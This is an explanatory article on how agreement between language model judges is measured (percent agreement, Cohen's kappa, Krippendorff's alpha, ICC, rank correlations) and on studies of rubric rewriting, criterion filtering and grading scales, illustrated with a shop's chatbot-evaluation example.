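# What makes language model judges agree or disagree with one another

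## How agreement between judges is measured

A language model judge is a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) instructed to label or score texts. Researchers use judges to mark exam answers, sort online comments, check summaries against their sources and, very often, compare other language models. An item is one thing that a judge scores. The rubric is the written instructions for scoring it, and a criterion is one requirement in the rubric. A panel is a group of judges that score the same items independently.

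Suppose an online shop wants to know how well its chatbot answers customers' questions about deliveries and refunds. It sends 100 of the chatbot's replies to two judges from different companies, with a one-line rubric: pass a reply if it answers the question and promises nothing that the shop's terms do not allow. Nobody at the shop has read the replies, so the shop can only compare the two judges' verdicts. If the verdicts match well, the shop will probably trust both judges.

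*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, justifies checking agreement on the grounds that when judges agree poorly, a benchmark's results depend on an arbitrary choice of judge. In *Magis-Bench*, Pires, Bonás and colleagues (2026) gave 23 language models exam questions for aspiring Brazilian magistrates and had four judges mark the answers. They took the judges' near-identical rankings as evidence that the judges respond to real differences in quality, but conceded that "agreement is not the same as correctness".

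*Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measurement in AI evaluation from Stanford AIMS Lab, distinguishes three kinds of agreement. Inter-judge agreement means that two judges give the same reply the same verdict. Human agreement means that the judges' verdicts match those of people. Self-agreement means that a judge repeats its own verdict when it receives the same reply again. The same statistics can be used to measure all three.

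### Pass or fail

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two judges return the same verdict. Suppose each of the shop's judges passes 90 of the 100 replies. Both pass the same 85, both fail the same 5, and they split on the remaining 10, so percent agreement is 90%. But two judges that each pass 90% of replies would agree on most of them by chance. If they chose verdicts at random at those rates, both would pass a reply 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and both would fail it 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, giving an expected agreement of 82%.

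Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, takes this luck out:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In this example, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and a negative value means less than expected by chance.

The next week's replies are worse, and each judge passes only 50. They again agree on 90 of 100, with 45 passes and 45 fails. Chance agreement is now 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 50%, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80. Kappa has nearly doubled, even though the judges split on ten replies in both weeks, because they now agree on a much larger share of the fails. In the first week, both judges failed 5 of the 15 replies that at least one of them failed. In the second week, both failed 45 of 55. A shop that wants to find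 its bad replies can therefore trust the second pair of lists much more.

Unbalanced labels can make this effect larger. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, give the example of a label that applies to 95% of items. Chance agreement is then 90.5%, so two raters who match on 90% of items agree slightly less often than they would by chance. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, describe a judge that fails every item. If people fail 90% of the items, this judge matches them 90% of the time but has a kappa of 0.

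*AgentJudgeBench* (2026) tests judges on the work of AI agents that call software tools. One of the judges, Prometheus-2, is a model built specially for judging. It gave exactly the same score as each of six general-purpose judges 42–52% of the time, but its kappa with them was only 0.01–0.07, meaning they agreed barely more often than expected by chance.

When most items get the same verdict, two judges can agree often and still have a low kappa. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox and have argued over it for decades. Kappa's defenders point out that when nearly everything passes, the few fails provide almost all the evidence that two judges can tell good from bad. Its critics object that no judge draws verdicts at random, and that kappa changes with the mix of items even if the judges stay the same. Both arguments seem right, so labels such as "moderate" for a kappa of 0.4 to 0.6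 and "substantial" for anything from 0.6 mean little unless the pass rates are reported with them.

Kappa also leaves out the direction of a disagreement, so it doesn't show which judge is more severe. Severity is a judge's general tendency to score lower than other judges do. In an example from Rao and Callison-Burch, adapted here to the shop, a severe judge fails 10 of 100 replies and a lenient judge fails 5 of those same 10. The two agree on 95 replies, and kappa is 0.64. Kappa would still be 0.64 if the two judges traded verdicts. To identify the stricter judge, the shop would need at least the two pass rates, or the full table of both judges' verdicts.

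### Scores on a scale

Many rubrics use a scale from 1 to 5 or from 0 to 10. Plain kappa counts a disagreement between 4 and 5 as seriously as one between 1 and 5. Weighted kappa penalizes disagreements more the further apart the scores are, but it still compares only two judges at a time.

Krippendorff's alpha handles any number of judges, copes with missing scores, and lets the researcher choose how to count distance. It works from disagreement instead of agreement:

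alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

On pass/fail verdicts, alpha adds almost nothing to Fleiss' kappa, the extension of kappa to many raters. Rao and Callison-Burch show that with three judges, 100 items and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.6, alpha is higher by about 0.001. They also found that the three usual correlations (Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's) are equal on pass/fail data. A paper that reports all three therefore gives no more evidence for its judge than a paper that reports one.

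The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between items. The rest comes from the judges, either because one is more severe or because they react differently to particular items. Rank correlation measures only how similarly two judges order the items. Spearman's rho compares the items' positions in the two rankings. Kendall's tau is the share of item pairs that the judges order alike minus the share that they order differently.

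These measures can produce very different results for the same scores. For example, the shop's judges might score five replies, each out of ten. The first judge gives 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. The second scores every reply two points higher, giving 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9.

| Measure | Value here | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 0% | luck, and the size of each gap |
| Cohen's kappa, unweighted | −0.14 | the size of each gap |
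| Krippendorff's alpha, squared distances | 0.40 | whether the gaps come from severity or from erratic scoring |
| ICC for absolute agreement | 0.56 | the same |
| ICC for consistency | 1.00 | a constant difference in severity |
| Rank correlation | 1.00 | severity, and the size of each gap |

The squared gap between the judges is 4 for every reply, and the average squared gap between two scores picked at random from all ten is 6.67, so alpha is 1 − 4/6.67 = 0.40. For the ICC, the variance from differences between the replies is 2.5 and the variance from the difference in severity is 2, so the replies' share is 2.5/4.5 = 0.56. The ICC for consistency is 1 because it leaves the severity term out of the sum.

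Which value matters depends on how the shop will use the scores. If it wants to find its worst reply, both judges identify the same one. If it sends back every reply that scores below 6 for correction, it will send back three using the first judge's scores and one using the second's. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, reports several statistics side by side because a judge whose scores differ from human graders' scores by a large constant amount can still correlate highly with them, and a high correlation does not guarantee agreement on which answers pass.

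The ICC depends on the spread of the items, much as kappa depends on the balance of labels. If all five replies were about equally good, the replies' share of the variation would shrink and the ICC would fall, even if the judges were just as careful. The ICC also has one version for a single judge and another for the average of several, so two studies that report "the ICC" may be describing different things. A single-judge ICC of 0.5 becomes 0.8 for the mean of four judges, provided that their errors are independent.

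Comparing a measure of absolute agreement, such as alpha, with a measure of order, such as Spearman's rho, helps to show why judges disagree. *MÖVE* used three judges, GPT-4o Mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral-Large-3, on 200 samples. If the judges had ranked the answers alike but used the scale differently, alpha would have been low and rho high. The two were similar, which means that the judges disagreed about which answers were better, a more serious fault in a benchmark meant to rank systems.

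The cause of disagreement can also differ between criteria. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026) compares two ways of answering questions from a small collection of research papers, with two judges scoring 26 answers. An early version of its analysis attributed the judges' disagreement mostly to a difference in level. Fuller statistics supported this explanation for some criteria but contradicted it for groundedness, which is how well an answer is supported by its sources. For groundedness, the rank correlation was indistinguishable from zero, and a version of the agreement statistic that removes any constant shift between the judges was only 0.32. With 26 answers, that estimate is imprecise, but it is far below the 0.81 that the same judges reached on whether an answer combined material from at least two papers.

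### Single answers and whole systems

Researchers can measure agreement on single criteria, on whole answers, or on the average scores of the systems that wrote the answers. Agreement is usually higher on whole answers than on single criteria, and highest on system averages.

In *Magis-Bench*, 23 models each answered 74 questions, and four judges scored the answers from 0 to 10 using the examiners' official rubrics. Pires and colleagues ranked the models by their average score from each judge and compared the four rankings. Kendall's W, which extends rank correlation to more than two judges and runs from 0 to 1, was 0.984. Tau between pairs of judges ranged from 0.897 to 0.945, which means that any two judges ordered only about 7 to 13 of the 253 possible pairs of models differently.

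The W of 0.984 is little evidence of agreement on single answers, for which Pires and colleagues give no agreement figure. If a judge's mark on each answer were off by two points in either direction, a large error on a ten-point scale, most of the errors would cancel over 74 questions, leaving an error of about 2/√74, or 0.23 points, in a model's average. The averages of the 23 models range from 1.82 to 6.97, so judges that disagreed on many individual answers could still produce almost the same ranking.

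Rankings also don't show how severe each judge is. Gemini-3-Pro gave the best model 7.43 and the runner-up 7.29, while GPT-5.1 gave them 6.45 and 6.08. Of the four judges, Gemini-3-Pro gave the highest score to 19 of the 23 models, yet its ranking stayed close to the others'. This is the same pattern as in the two-point example, but on a real benchmark and with a gap roughly half as large.

*SLR-Eval* (2026) asks AI agents to find flaws in design proposals for software such as Linux and Kubernetes and to suggest repairs. It checks their suggestions against 1,726 yes/no criteria taken from what human experts had said, which makes 39,698 decisions across 23 agents. Three judge models made each decision three times, giving nine verdicts. Two verdicts on the same decision matched 94.08% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.836. These two figures imply that chance alone would have produced matches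 about 64% of the time, a high rate because most criteria went unmet. All nine verdicts matched on 85.79% of decisions. This figure is lower than the pairwise one because a single differing verdict breaks unanimity but leaves 28 of the 36 possible pairs matching.

That is strong agreement on individual decisions, without averaging, and it is more informative about a judge than a similar figure for a ranking. It slightly overstates agreement between the models, though, because a quarter of the 36 pairs compare two runs of the same model. *SLR-Eval* also compares the models' majority verdicts with one another on a sample of 852 decisions, where kappa ranged from 0.76 to 0.82.

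A judge that agrees only weakly with people on single items can still rank systems much as they do, but it may not. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges redo 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users see two anonymous responses and vote for the better one. The judges' kappas against the human votes were low, from 0.05 to 0.30. Han and Kim then ranked the nine systems by each judge's choices and by the human votes. Claude Haiku 4.5, with a kappa of 0.27, ordered only two of the 36 pairs of systems differently from the voters, while Claude Opus 5.5, at 0.20, reversed six and GPT-6 Luna, at 0.05, reversed 15.

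Han and Kim preregistered a prediction that rankings would hold up, with a median tau above 0.8, but the median was 0.67. Averaging cancels out errors that vary in direction, but not a consistent preference for one system's style, which biases the ranking. The low kappas should also be interpreted with caution, because each comparison has one user's vote, and another user might well have voted the other way.

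Even within one level, kappa can be averaged across criteria or computed on all the decisions pooled together. Rao and Callison-Burch describe a rubric with two criteria, where kappa is 0.9 on an easy one that most answers meet and 0.2 on a hard one that few answers meet. Averaging the two gives 0.55. Pooling the decisions gives a figure above 0.8, partly because the judges' shared tendency to pass the easy criterion and fail the hard one then counts as agreement beyond chance. A single reported kappa for a rubric could be either figure. *DV-World* (2026), a benchmark for agents that draw charts, avoids the ambiguity by naming a statistic for each of three levels: alpha or weighted kappa for rubric items, the ICC for whole cases, and Kendall's tau for the final leaderboard.

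### When a judge contradicts itself

A language model usually picks its words with some randomness, so the same request can produce different verdicts. Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three open models three times each with identical prompts and settings. On SummaC, where the judge decides whether a summary is consistent with its source, alpha between a model's own runs was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen 3. On MT-Bench, where the judge compares two chatbots' conversations, the values were 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56 respectively. Even Qwen 3, the most consistent, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of the MT-Bench items.

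A judge that is inconsistent across runs cannot agree well with any other judge. If each of the shop's judges has a usual verdict for every reply but returns the opposite on one run in ten, two runs of the same judge match 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Two judges with the same usual verdict on every reply also match only 82% of the time, which gives a kappa of 0.64 if half the replies pass. The shortfall of 0.36 comes entirely from the judges' inconsistency, not from the rubric or the replies. As a rough rule, agreement between two judges cannot exceed the square root of the product of their self-agreements, unless their reversals coincide. For Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 on MT-Bench, that ceiling would be about 0.39.

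Newer judges give more consistent verdicts when a comparison is repeated. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges from nine providers in March and April 2026, with the temperature, which controls randomness, set to zero. Alpha between repeated runs averaged about 0.94 on MT-Bench and 0.91 on JudgeBench, a harder set of questions with objectively correct answers. Han and Kim reran 500 of their comparisons twice, and the share with three identical verdicts ranged from 81% for GPT-6 Luna to 100% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The settings and the models each explain part of the difference from the older results, but these studies do not separate the two effects.

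Turning off a judge's randomness makes its verdicts repeatable but not more accurate. When Haldar and Hockenmaier tested this on SummaC, Qwen 3's accuracy against human labels, balanced across the two classes, was 79.2% with randomness off and averaged 79.4% for single runs with it on. Taking the majority verdict of three such runs raised accuracy to 80.6%. The other two models were also slightly less accurate with randomness off, and gained a little over two points from the majority vote.

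A judge can also make the same mistake consistently. Qwen 3 8B, a small model in Norman and colleagues' study, had the highest self-agreement on MT-Bench, 0.992. But it was reacting consistently to which response came first, and its verdict changed on 19% of MT-Bench items and 37% of JudgeBench items when the researchers swapped the order of the two responses.

### Raw agreement and kappa across 21 judges

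In their main comparison, Norman and colleagues measured human agreement by how often each judge matched the reference labels of three benchmarks, both before and after correcting for chance. The third benchmark, RewardBench, consists of pairs of responses in which one is known to be better.

| Benchmark | Raw agreement, 21 judges | Cohen's kappa | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.79–0.85 | 0.38–0.51 | about 39 points |
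| JudgeBench | 0.65–0.96 | 0.27–0.88 | about 24 points |
| RewardBench | 0.83–0.96 | 0.62–0.90 | about 10 points |

On MT-Bench, every judge scored fairly well on raw agreement but only moderately on kappa. The judges' ranking also depended on the measure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest raw agreement but ranked fourth on kappa. Claude Sonnet 4 was slightly ahead of Llama 3.3 70B on raw agreement (0.843 against 0.841) but eight places behind it on kappa.

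Chance correction can explain only part of the gap between raw agreement and kappa on MT-Bench, though Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to it. The labels are "first", "second" and "tie", and they give the chance level as about one third. Raw agreement of 0.85 would then correspond to a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.78, but they report about 0.48. Their raw figure probably leaves out the items that people had called a tie, while kappa apparently includes them. If so, the judges lose much of their kappa on ties, where preferences are weak and either verdict is easy to defend. On RewardBench, which has two evenly balanced labels, chance correction accounts for nearly all of the gap. Raw agreement of 0.956 implies a kappa of 0.91, and the reported value is 0.90.

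Chance agreement was 82% in the shop's week with a 90% pass rate and 50% in the week with an even split. This contradicts Norman and colleagues' further claim that balanced labels raise chance agreement. Their advice to report kappa next to the raw figure still holds after both corrections. Rao and Callison-Burch reviewed 24 papers on language model judges and found that hardly any presented how they handled ties, refusals and invalid answers as a deliberate choice. The choice affects the result, because dropping such cases, counting them as fails and keeping them as a third label give three different agreement figures for the same verdicts.

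Agreement between people on MT-Bench is not much higher. Haldar and Hockenmaier found a raw agreement of 0.83 and an alpha of 0.48 between human raters on the 761 items that had at least two. A judge with a kappa near 0.5 on this benchmark may therefore agree with a person about as well as another person does.

### Five places to look for a cause

Even a well-chosen agreement figure does not show why judges agree or disagree. When the shop's judges disagree on ten replies, there may be any of five causes.

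- The rubric. "Promises nothing that the shop's terms do not allow" leaves open whether a vague reassurance counts as a promise.
- The item. A reply may be half right, or so garbled that either verdict is fair.
- The information. A judge that has the shop's terms in front of it can check a promise, and one that has only the reply must guess.
- The author. A judge may score the same words differently if it learns that a person wrote them, or if a model of its own family did.
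- The judge. Models differ in severity and in what their training taught them to notice, and they also share errors.

Each of the five causes can produce agreement as well as disagreement, so kappas of 0.44 and 0.80 are both compatible with all five. Two judges may match because the replies are clear or because both make the same mistake.

The basic test is to change one of the five and hold the other four fixed. The shop could rewrite its vague clause and send the same 100 replies to the same two judges. Or it could keep the rubric and remove the shop's terms. An experiment that removes one input is called an ablation. Holding the judge fixed takes care because providers update their models, sometimes silently, so a run in June may not use the same judge as a run in March. The shop also needs to repeat the original run with nothing changed, because an inconsistent judge will change some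 verdicts anyway. A change counts as having an effect only if it shifts more verdicts than the repeat did.

Experiments of this kind need to report pass rates and raw agreement alongside a chance-corrected figure such as kappa, because kappa can fall even when the judges disagree no more than before. If the rewritten clause is more lenient, and both judges' pass rates rise from 50 to 90 in 100 while they still agree on 90 replies, kappa drops from 0.80 to 0.44. A reader who saw only kappa would conclude that the new wording had confused the judges. When several of the five causes vary at once, a crossed design, in which every judge scores every item under every condition, lets statistical models such as variance components and Rasch models divide the disagreement between the causes. A new clause can also lead both judges to the same wrong verdict, so it would help the shop to have a person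 read some of the replies before and after the change.

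## Rewriting the unclear parts of a rubric

The shop's rubric does not make clear whether a vague reassurance, such as "we'll do our best to get it to you soon", counts as a promise. If judges disagree about such replies, the obvious remedy is to rewrite the clause. A shop with a long rubric could automate this without labeling any replies, by using the judges' disagreements to find unclear clauses and having a language model rewrite them.

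Han and Kim tested such a procedure in *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026). On one of three datasets, it increased agreement among the judges, but it did not bring their judgments detectably closer to people's.

### The procedure

The procedure has four steps.

1. An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, splits the rubric into clauses that each state one requirement.
2. Five judges score a development set, which is a fifth of the items and plays no part in the final test. Each judge gives a verdict on every clause (pass, fail or not applicable) and a reason of one or two sentences.
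3. For each clause, a script counts how often the ten possible pairs of judges gave different verdicts. It selects the clauses with the highest rates, up to five per rubric and never more than half of the rubric's clauses.
4. The editor rewrites each selected clause once. It sees the clause, the items on which the judges split, and their reasons. If all five judges passed some development items and all five failed others, the script attaches up to two such pairs to the clause as examples.

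At most half the clauses are selected for rewriting, which leaves enough for a control. In the control, the editor rewrites the same number of clauses, drawn at random from those not selected, under the same instructions and the same rule for examples. Without the control, a rise in agreement would show only that rewriting helps, not that the choice of clauses matters, because adding examples to any clause can raise agreement.

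Han and Kim also planned to use ordinary code to check simple clauses, such as a ban on repetition. The editor found none of the 75 clauses suitable, so the study did not test that idea.

### What the rewriting changed

Han and Kim used three datasets that already had human scores. SummEval contributed 400 machine-written summaries of news articles, which three experts had scored from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. HealthBench contributed 1,000 cases in which physicians had decided whether a chatbot's answer in a medical conversation met one criterion. USR Topical-Chat contributed 360 chat replies that people had scored on six qualities. The judges were Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

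Every judge scored every test item under six versions of the rubric:

- the original guidelines
- the same guidelines set out as a list of clauses
- the list with the contested clauses rewritten
- the list with randomly chosen other clauses rewritten
- a single rewrite of the whole rubric by an editor that knew nothing of the disagreements
- a judging prompt from earlier published work

This took 129,770 requests, which cost $237 and ran for about a day. Before the main run, Han and Kim committed to nine comparisons and to counting a change in Krippendorff's alpha as an effect only if it was at least 0.05 and its 95% confidence interval excluded zero.

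| Dataset | Alpha, compared with the original | Alpha, compared with the control | Human agreement, compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | +0.074 (0.047 to 0.097) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| HealthBench | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | +0.003 (−0.017 to 0.023) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| USR | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.007 (−0.009 to 0.023) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

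The last column shows how closely the panel's combined score matches the human scores, measured by Kendall's tau for SummEval, Spearman's rho for USR, and macro F1 for HealthBench. Macro F1 is a measure of accuracy that gives "met" and "not met" equal weight.

On SummEval, inter-judge alpha rose from 0.577 to 0.646 after the editor rewrote six of the 14 clauses, chosen because the judges disagreed over them. When the editor instead rewrote six control clauses, alpha was 0.572. Added examples cannot explain the difference, because across the three datasets 16 of the 23 control clauses received examples, compared with 12 of the 23 contested ones. The judges' disagreements had therefore identified clauses whose wording affected agreement.

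Agreement with humans on SummEval hardly changed after the contested clauses were rewritten, with a tau of 0.501 before and 0.494 after, though the interval includes a small gain and a somewhat larger loss. The control, which rewrote random clauses, did slightly better, at 0.516. On all three datasets, agreement with humans was lower after rewriting contested clauses than after rewriting random ones, by 0.022, 0.007 and 0.012. This is weak evidence that targeting contested clauses does harm. The intervals for all three differences include zero, although the one for SummEval only just does, and if there were no real difference, all three would favor the control about one time in eight.

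### Why two datasets showed no effect

On HealthBench the editor rewrote only five of 34 criteria, and those five applied to 120 of the 799 test cases. Alpha on those 120 cases would have had to rise by about 0.33 to raise the overall alpha by 0.05. The editor could reword the five criteria but not add examples, because none of them had both development items that all judges passed and development items that all judges failed.

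Han and Kim also mention that physicians disagree with one another on HealthBench. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that physicians split on 22.5% of cases, and that the criterion explains only 3.6–6.9% of the variation in whether they split. Disagreement among physicians limits how far any judge can agree with them, but it does not explain why the judges did not agree more with one another.

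Human agreement on HealthBench fell by 0.023, with an interval that excludes zero. Han and Kim do not report this as a decline because it is not statistically significant after correcting for nine tests.

On USR, inter-judge alpha rose by 0.027, about half the required amount. Han and Kim suggest that the dataset was too small and that little disagreement was left to remove, since alpha on three of the six qualities was already above 0.7 in the development set. Rewriting random clauses raised alpha almost as much, so the gain probably did not depend on choosing the contested ones. The study cannot show which of these explanations is right for either dataset.

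### The editor was also a judge

Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the edits and was also one of the five judges, along with two other Claude models. If models from the same family are unusually good at interpreting each other's wording, some of the new agreement could come from that rather than from clearer clauses.

Two findings on SummEval suggest that family resemblance is not the whole explanation. When the same editor rewrote the control clauses, agreement between judges barely changed. Average weighted kappa also rose more among the three small judges from different companies (0.578 to 0.654) than among the three Claude judges (0.707 to 0.757), although Claude Haiku 4.5 belongs to both groups, which weakens this comparison. On HealthBench, kappa rose slightly among the Claude judges (0.410 to 0.418) and fell among the small ones (0.378 to 0.339), which is the pattern family resemblance would produce.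 Repeating the experiment with an editor from a company that has no judge on the panel would help settle the question.

### A criterion that two judges scored backwards

Before the main run, Han and Kim checked the judges on invented items with obvious answers. A response passes one HealthBench criterion only if it does not ask the user for more information. The criterion has two steps in which "yes" means fail, but the judge must record "criteria_met = true" if both steps pass.

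In the test conversation, the user says that printed visit summaries are at Desk Azure and that no other information is needed, then asks where to collect one. The bad response only asks which desk the directory names and what the user is collecting. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that the response asks follow-up questions and so fails the first step. But it then recorded the criterion as met, "meaning it fails the rubric requirement". GPT-6 Luna gave the same wrong verdict without an explanation, so its error may have had another cause.

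Haiku interpreted the response correctly but recorded the opposite of its conclusion. Plainer wording might prevent this, such as "record true if the response asks the user for nothing, and false if it asks for anything". This rewording is safe because the original criterion has only one sensible reading.

The procedure did not select this criterion for rewriting, which shows how it can miss a bad clause. It relies on disagreement between judges, so it can't detect a clause that they all misread in the same way. If two of five judges score an item backwards and three score it correctly, six of the ten pairs of judges differ. If all five score it backwards, no pair differs, and the clause appears to be clear.

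Some judges often give the same verdict even when a criterion is reversed. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite HealthBench criteria to mean the opposite and left the conversations and responses unchanged. The judge's verdict should have flipped every time, but it flipped in only 16.8% of cases for one model's responses and 32.2% for another's. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, is small and old, and some of the rewritten criteria may not have been true opposites, so these figures are weak evidence about current large models.

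### How clearer wording can produce the wrong consensus

Many unclear clauses have two sensible readings, and the people whose judgment matters may accept only one. Suppose the shop uses a panel of five judges to grade its 100 replies, 20 of which contain a vague reassurance. Three judges pass these 20 replies and two fail them, while the shop's manager would fail them all. All five judges agree with the manager on the other 80.

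The editor can clarify the clause leniently, by counting a reassurance as a promise only if it names a date or an amount, or strictly, by counting any reassurance about delivery as a promise.

| Clause | Average agreement between two judges | Average agreement with the manager |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 88% | 88% |
| Rewritten, lenient | 100% | 80% |
| Rewritten, strict | 100% | 100% |

Both rewrites make the judges agree with one another every time, but the editor cannot tell from the judges' verdicts alone which one the manager would want. If the editor chose the strict reading 40% of the time, as often as the judges did, expected agreement with the manager would be 0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 80% = 88%, the same as before the rewrite. An editor that always followed the majority of judges would lower it to 80%.

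If this happened over several clauses, it would produce the SummEval result, where judges agreed more with one another but no more with humans. Han and Kim offer the same explanation, that the editor may settle on a reading that is consistent but not the annotators' own. Their experiment doesn't prove it, because they did not check which reading the experts held. The rewritten clauses may instead have mattered little to the experts' scores.

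Averaging the judges' scores may add to the problem. While the shop's judges are split, the vague replies get a middling average and rank below the good ones. After the lenient rewrite, the vague replies tie with the good ones, so the panel's scores no longer reflect a distinction the manager would make. Han and Kim also averaged five scores on SummEval, so some of the disagreement they removed may have carried useful information.

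The risk is probably greatest where the text doesn't settle which reading is right. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna et al., 2026) compared five judges with human raters on answers in Indian languages. On two subjective criteria, the judges agreed with one another about as much as people did, but their agreement with people was only 58% and 66% of that level, compared with 88% on a criterion with a checkable answer.

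Shared wording can also make judges agree much more without any sign that their judgments have improved. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026), three judges from different companies wrote their own rubrics before scoring texts. The average correlation between judges was 0.22 on texts by DeepSeek-R1 and 0.25 on texts by Qwen3-235B. When the judges had to use the same five headings, such as style and structure, but still wrote their own criteria under them, the correlations rose to 0.54 and 0.70. The study had no human scores, so the extra agreement could reflect either better judging or a shared habit.

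Han and Kim recommend using the judges' disagreements to find unclear clauses, then using a small set of human labels or the annotators' original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean. The shop's manager could do this by labeling a few of the 20 vague replies.

### Dropping contested criteria instead

The shop could also delete a clause on which its judges split. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, do this automatically. They score each criterion by how often all the judges gave the same verdict:

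measurability = (1 + answers with a unanimous verdict) / (2 + all answers)

A criterion with nine unanimous verdicts out of ten scores 10/12, or 0.83, and one with seven scores 8/12, or 0.67. Chen and colleagues' strictest setting keeps only criteria that score at least 0.80. The method needs at least three judges, because with two judges, a unanimous verdict is just agreement between one pair.

On JudgmentBench, a set of legal tasks with human labels, this filter raised kappa between the judges' majority verdict and the human labels from 0.604 to 0.743. Agreement with humans rose more than it did with any rewrite in Han and Kim's study, though the data and measures differ. The filter removes criteria on which the judges did worse and recalculates kappa on the rest, so the two figures describe different rubrics and no verdict improves.

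The filter reduces what the rubric covers. On two groups of financial tasks, it kept 286 of 624 criteria in one group and 81 of 195 in the other. If the shop dropped its clause about promises, its judges would agree more, but the shop would no longer detect replies that promise refunds it does not give.

Measurability also poorly predicts which criteria judges and people will score alike. Its correlation with agreement was 0.59 and 0.56 on the financial tasks, where a language model produced the reference labels, but only 0.13 on JudgmentBench, where people did. The JudgmentBench judges were also more lenient, passing 56–63% of cases while people passed 47%, and filtering did not fully remove this difference.

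### Edits that bring judges closer to people

Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, tested different kinds of rubric edits rather than choosing particular clauses to edit. Their two judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, scored school essays and responses to detailed instructions. The human raters used the original rubrics, and only the judges received the edited ones.

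Adding examples of scored texts, giving background on the task, and requesting a score for each criterion separately tended to raise human agreement. Huynh and colleagues also measured agreement between the two judges, which did not always move in the same direction as human agreement. All values in the table are Kendall's tau.

| Edit | GPT-4o with people | Llama with people | GPT-4o with Llama |
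|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following: separate requests for each criterion | 0.167 → 0.464 | 0.166 → 0.445 | 0.193 → 0.674 |
| Instruction following, one overall score: three examples added | 0.536 → 0.585 | 0.470 → 0.578 | 0.752 → 0.724 |
| Word choice in persuasive essays: examples and background added | 0.452 → 0.554 | 0.547 → 0.507 | 0.616 → 0.639 |

Asking each yes/no question in a separate request raised all three figures. When the judges had to answer all the questions about a response at once, they leaned heavily towards "yes". Huynh and colleagues suggest that an early impression of the text carries over from one criterion to the next.

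In the second row, both judges agreed more with people and slightly less with each other, although the gains in human agreement were not statistically significant. In the third, the judges agreed more with each other, but Llama agreed less with people. Someone who saw only the last column would have rejected the examples in the second row and approved them for both judges in the third.

Huynh and colleagues conclude that complex rubrics tend to lower agreement with people. GPT-4o's tau with people was 0.437 for persuasive essays, whose rubric combines several difficult decisions in one score, and 0.695 for essays about a set text, whose rubric is simpler. The essays also differed, so the gap may not be due to the rubrics alone. Splitting a rubric into separate criteria helped mainly with the persuasive essays. For the simpler rubrics, a single overall score usually matched people better than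 separate criteria scored in one request.

Who writes the additions may also matter. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for AI systems that write research reports, tested brief examples inside criteria written by experts. On reports by Google's research agent, the examples raised the judge's agreement with the experts, measured by macro F1, from 0.733 to 0.760. When a language model then expanded the criteria with further qualifiers and examples, agreement fell to 0.564.

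Han and Kim, by contrast, had a model rewrite the whole rubric but told it not to add requirements. Human agreement changed by less than 0.01 on every dataset. This suggests that the harm in *ResearchRubrics* came from the added content rather than from using a model to write it, though the studies also used different judges and tasks.

### The grading scale

The range of possible scores can affect human agreement. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six model judges each score the same 150 items from six benchmarks. They scored every item on three scales, all of which allowed fractions. The table gives intraclass correlations for absolute agreement.

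| Scale | Reliability of the six judges' average | Agreement between the judges' average and the students' average |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.944 | 0.853 |
| 0–10 | 0.950 | 0.805 |
| 0–100 | 0.947 | 0.840 |

The scale from 0 to 10 had the highest inter-judge agreement and the lowest human agreement. The inter-judge values are too close together to rank the scales. They are also high partly because they describe an average of six judges. By the usual conversion, a value of 0.944 for six judges corresponds to about 0.74 for a single judge.

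The best scale varied between benchmarks. On SummEval, the judges' agreement with human scores was 0.582 on the 0–5 scale and 0.463 on the 0–10 scale, but on MT-Bench it was 0.517 on the 0–5 scale and 0.570 on the 0–10 scale. Each of these figures comes from only 25 items. Reliability among the six male students fell from 0.904 on the 0–5 scale to 0.836 on the 0–10 scale, while among the six female students it stayed at about 0.93. Part of the lower agreement on the 0–10 scale may therefore come from less consistent human scores rather than from the judges.

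## Which texts and which questions divide models

When the shop's judges disagree about "we'll do our best to get it to you soon", the cause may be the reply rather than the rubric's clause about promises. To find out, researchers keep the rubric fixed and look at which items divide the judges. They can also ask several questions about the same items and compare how well the judges agree on each question.

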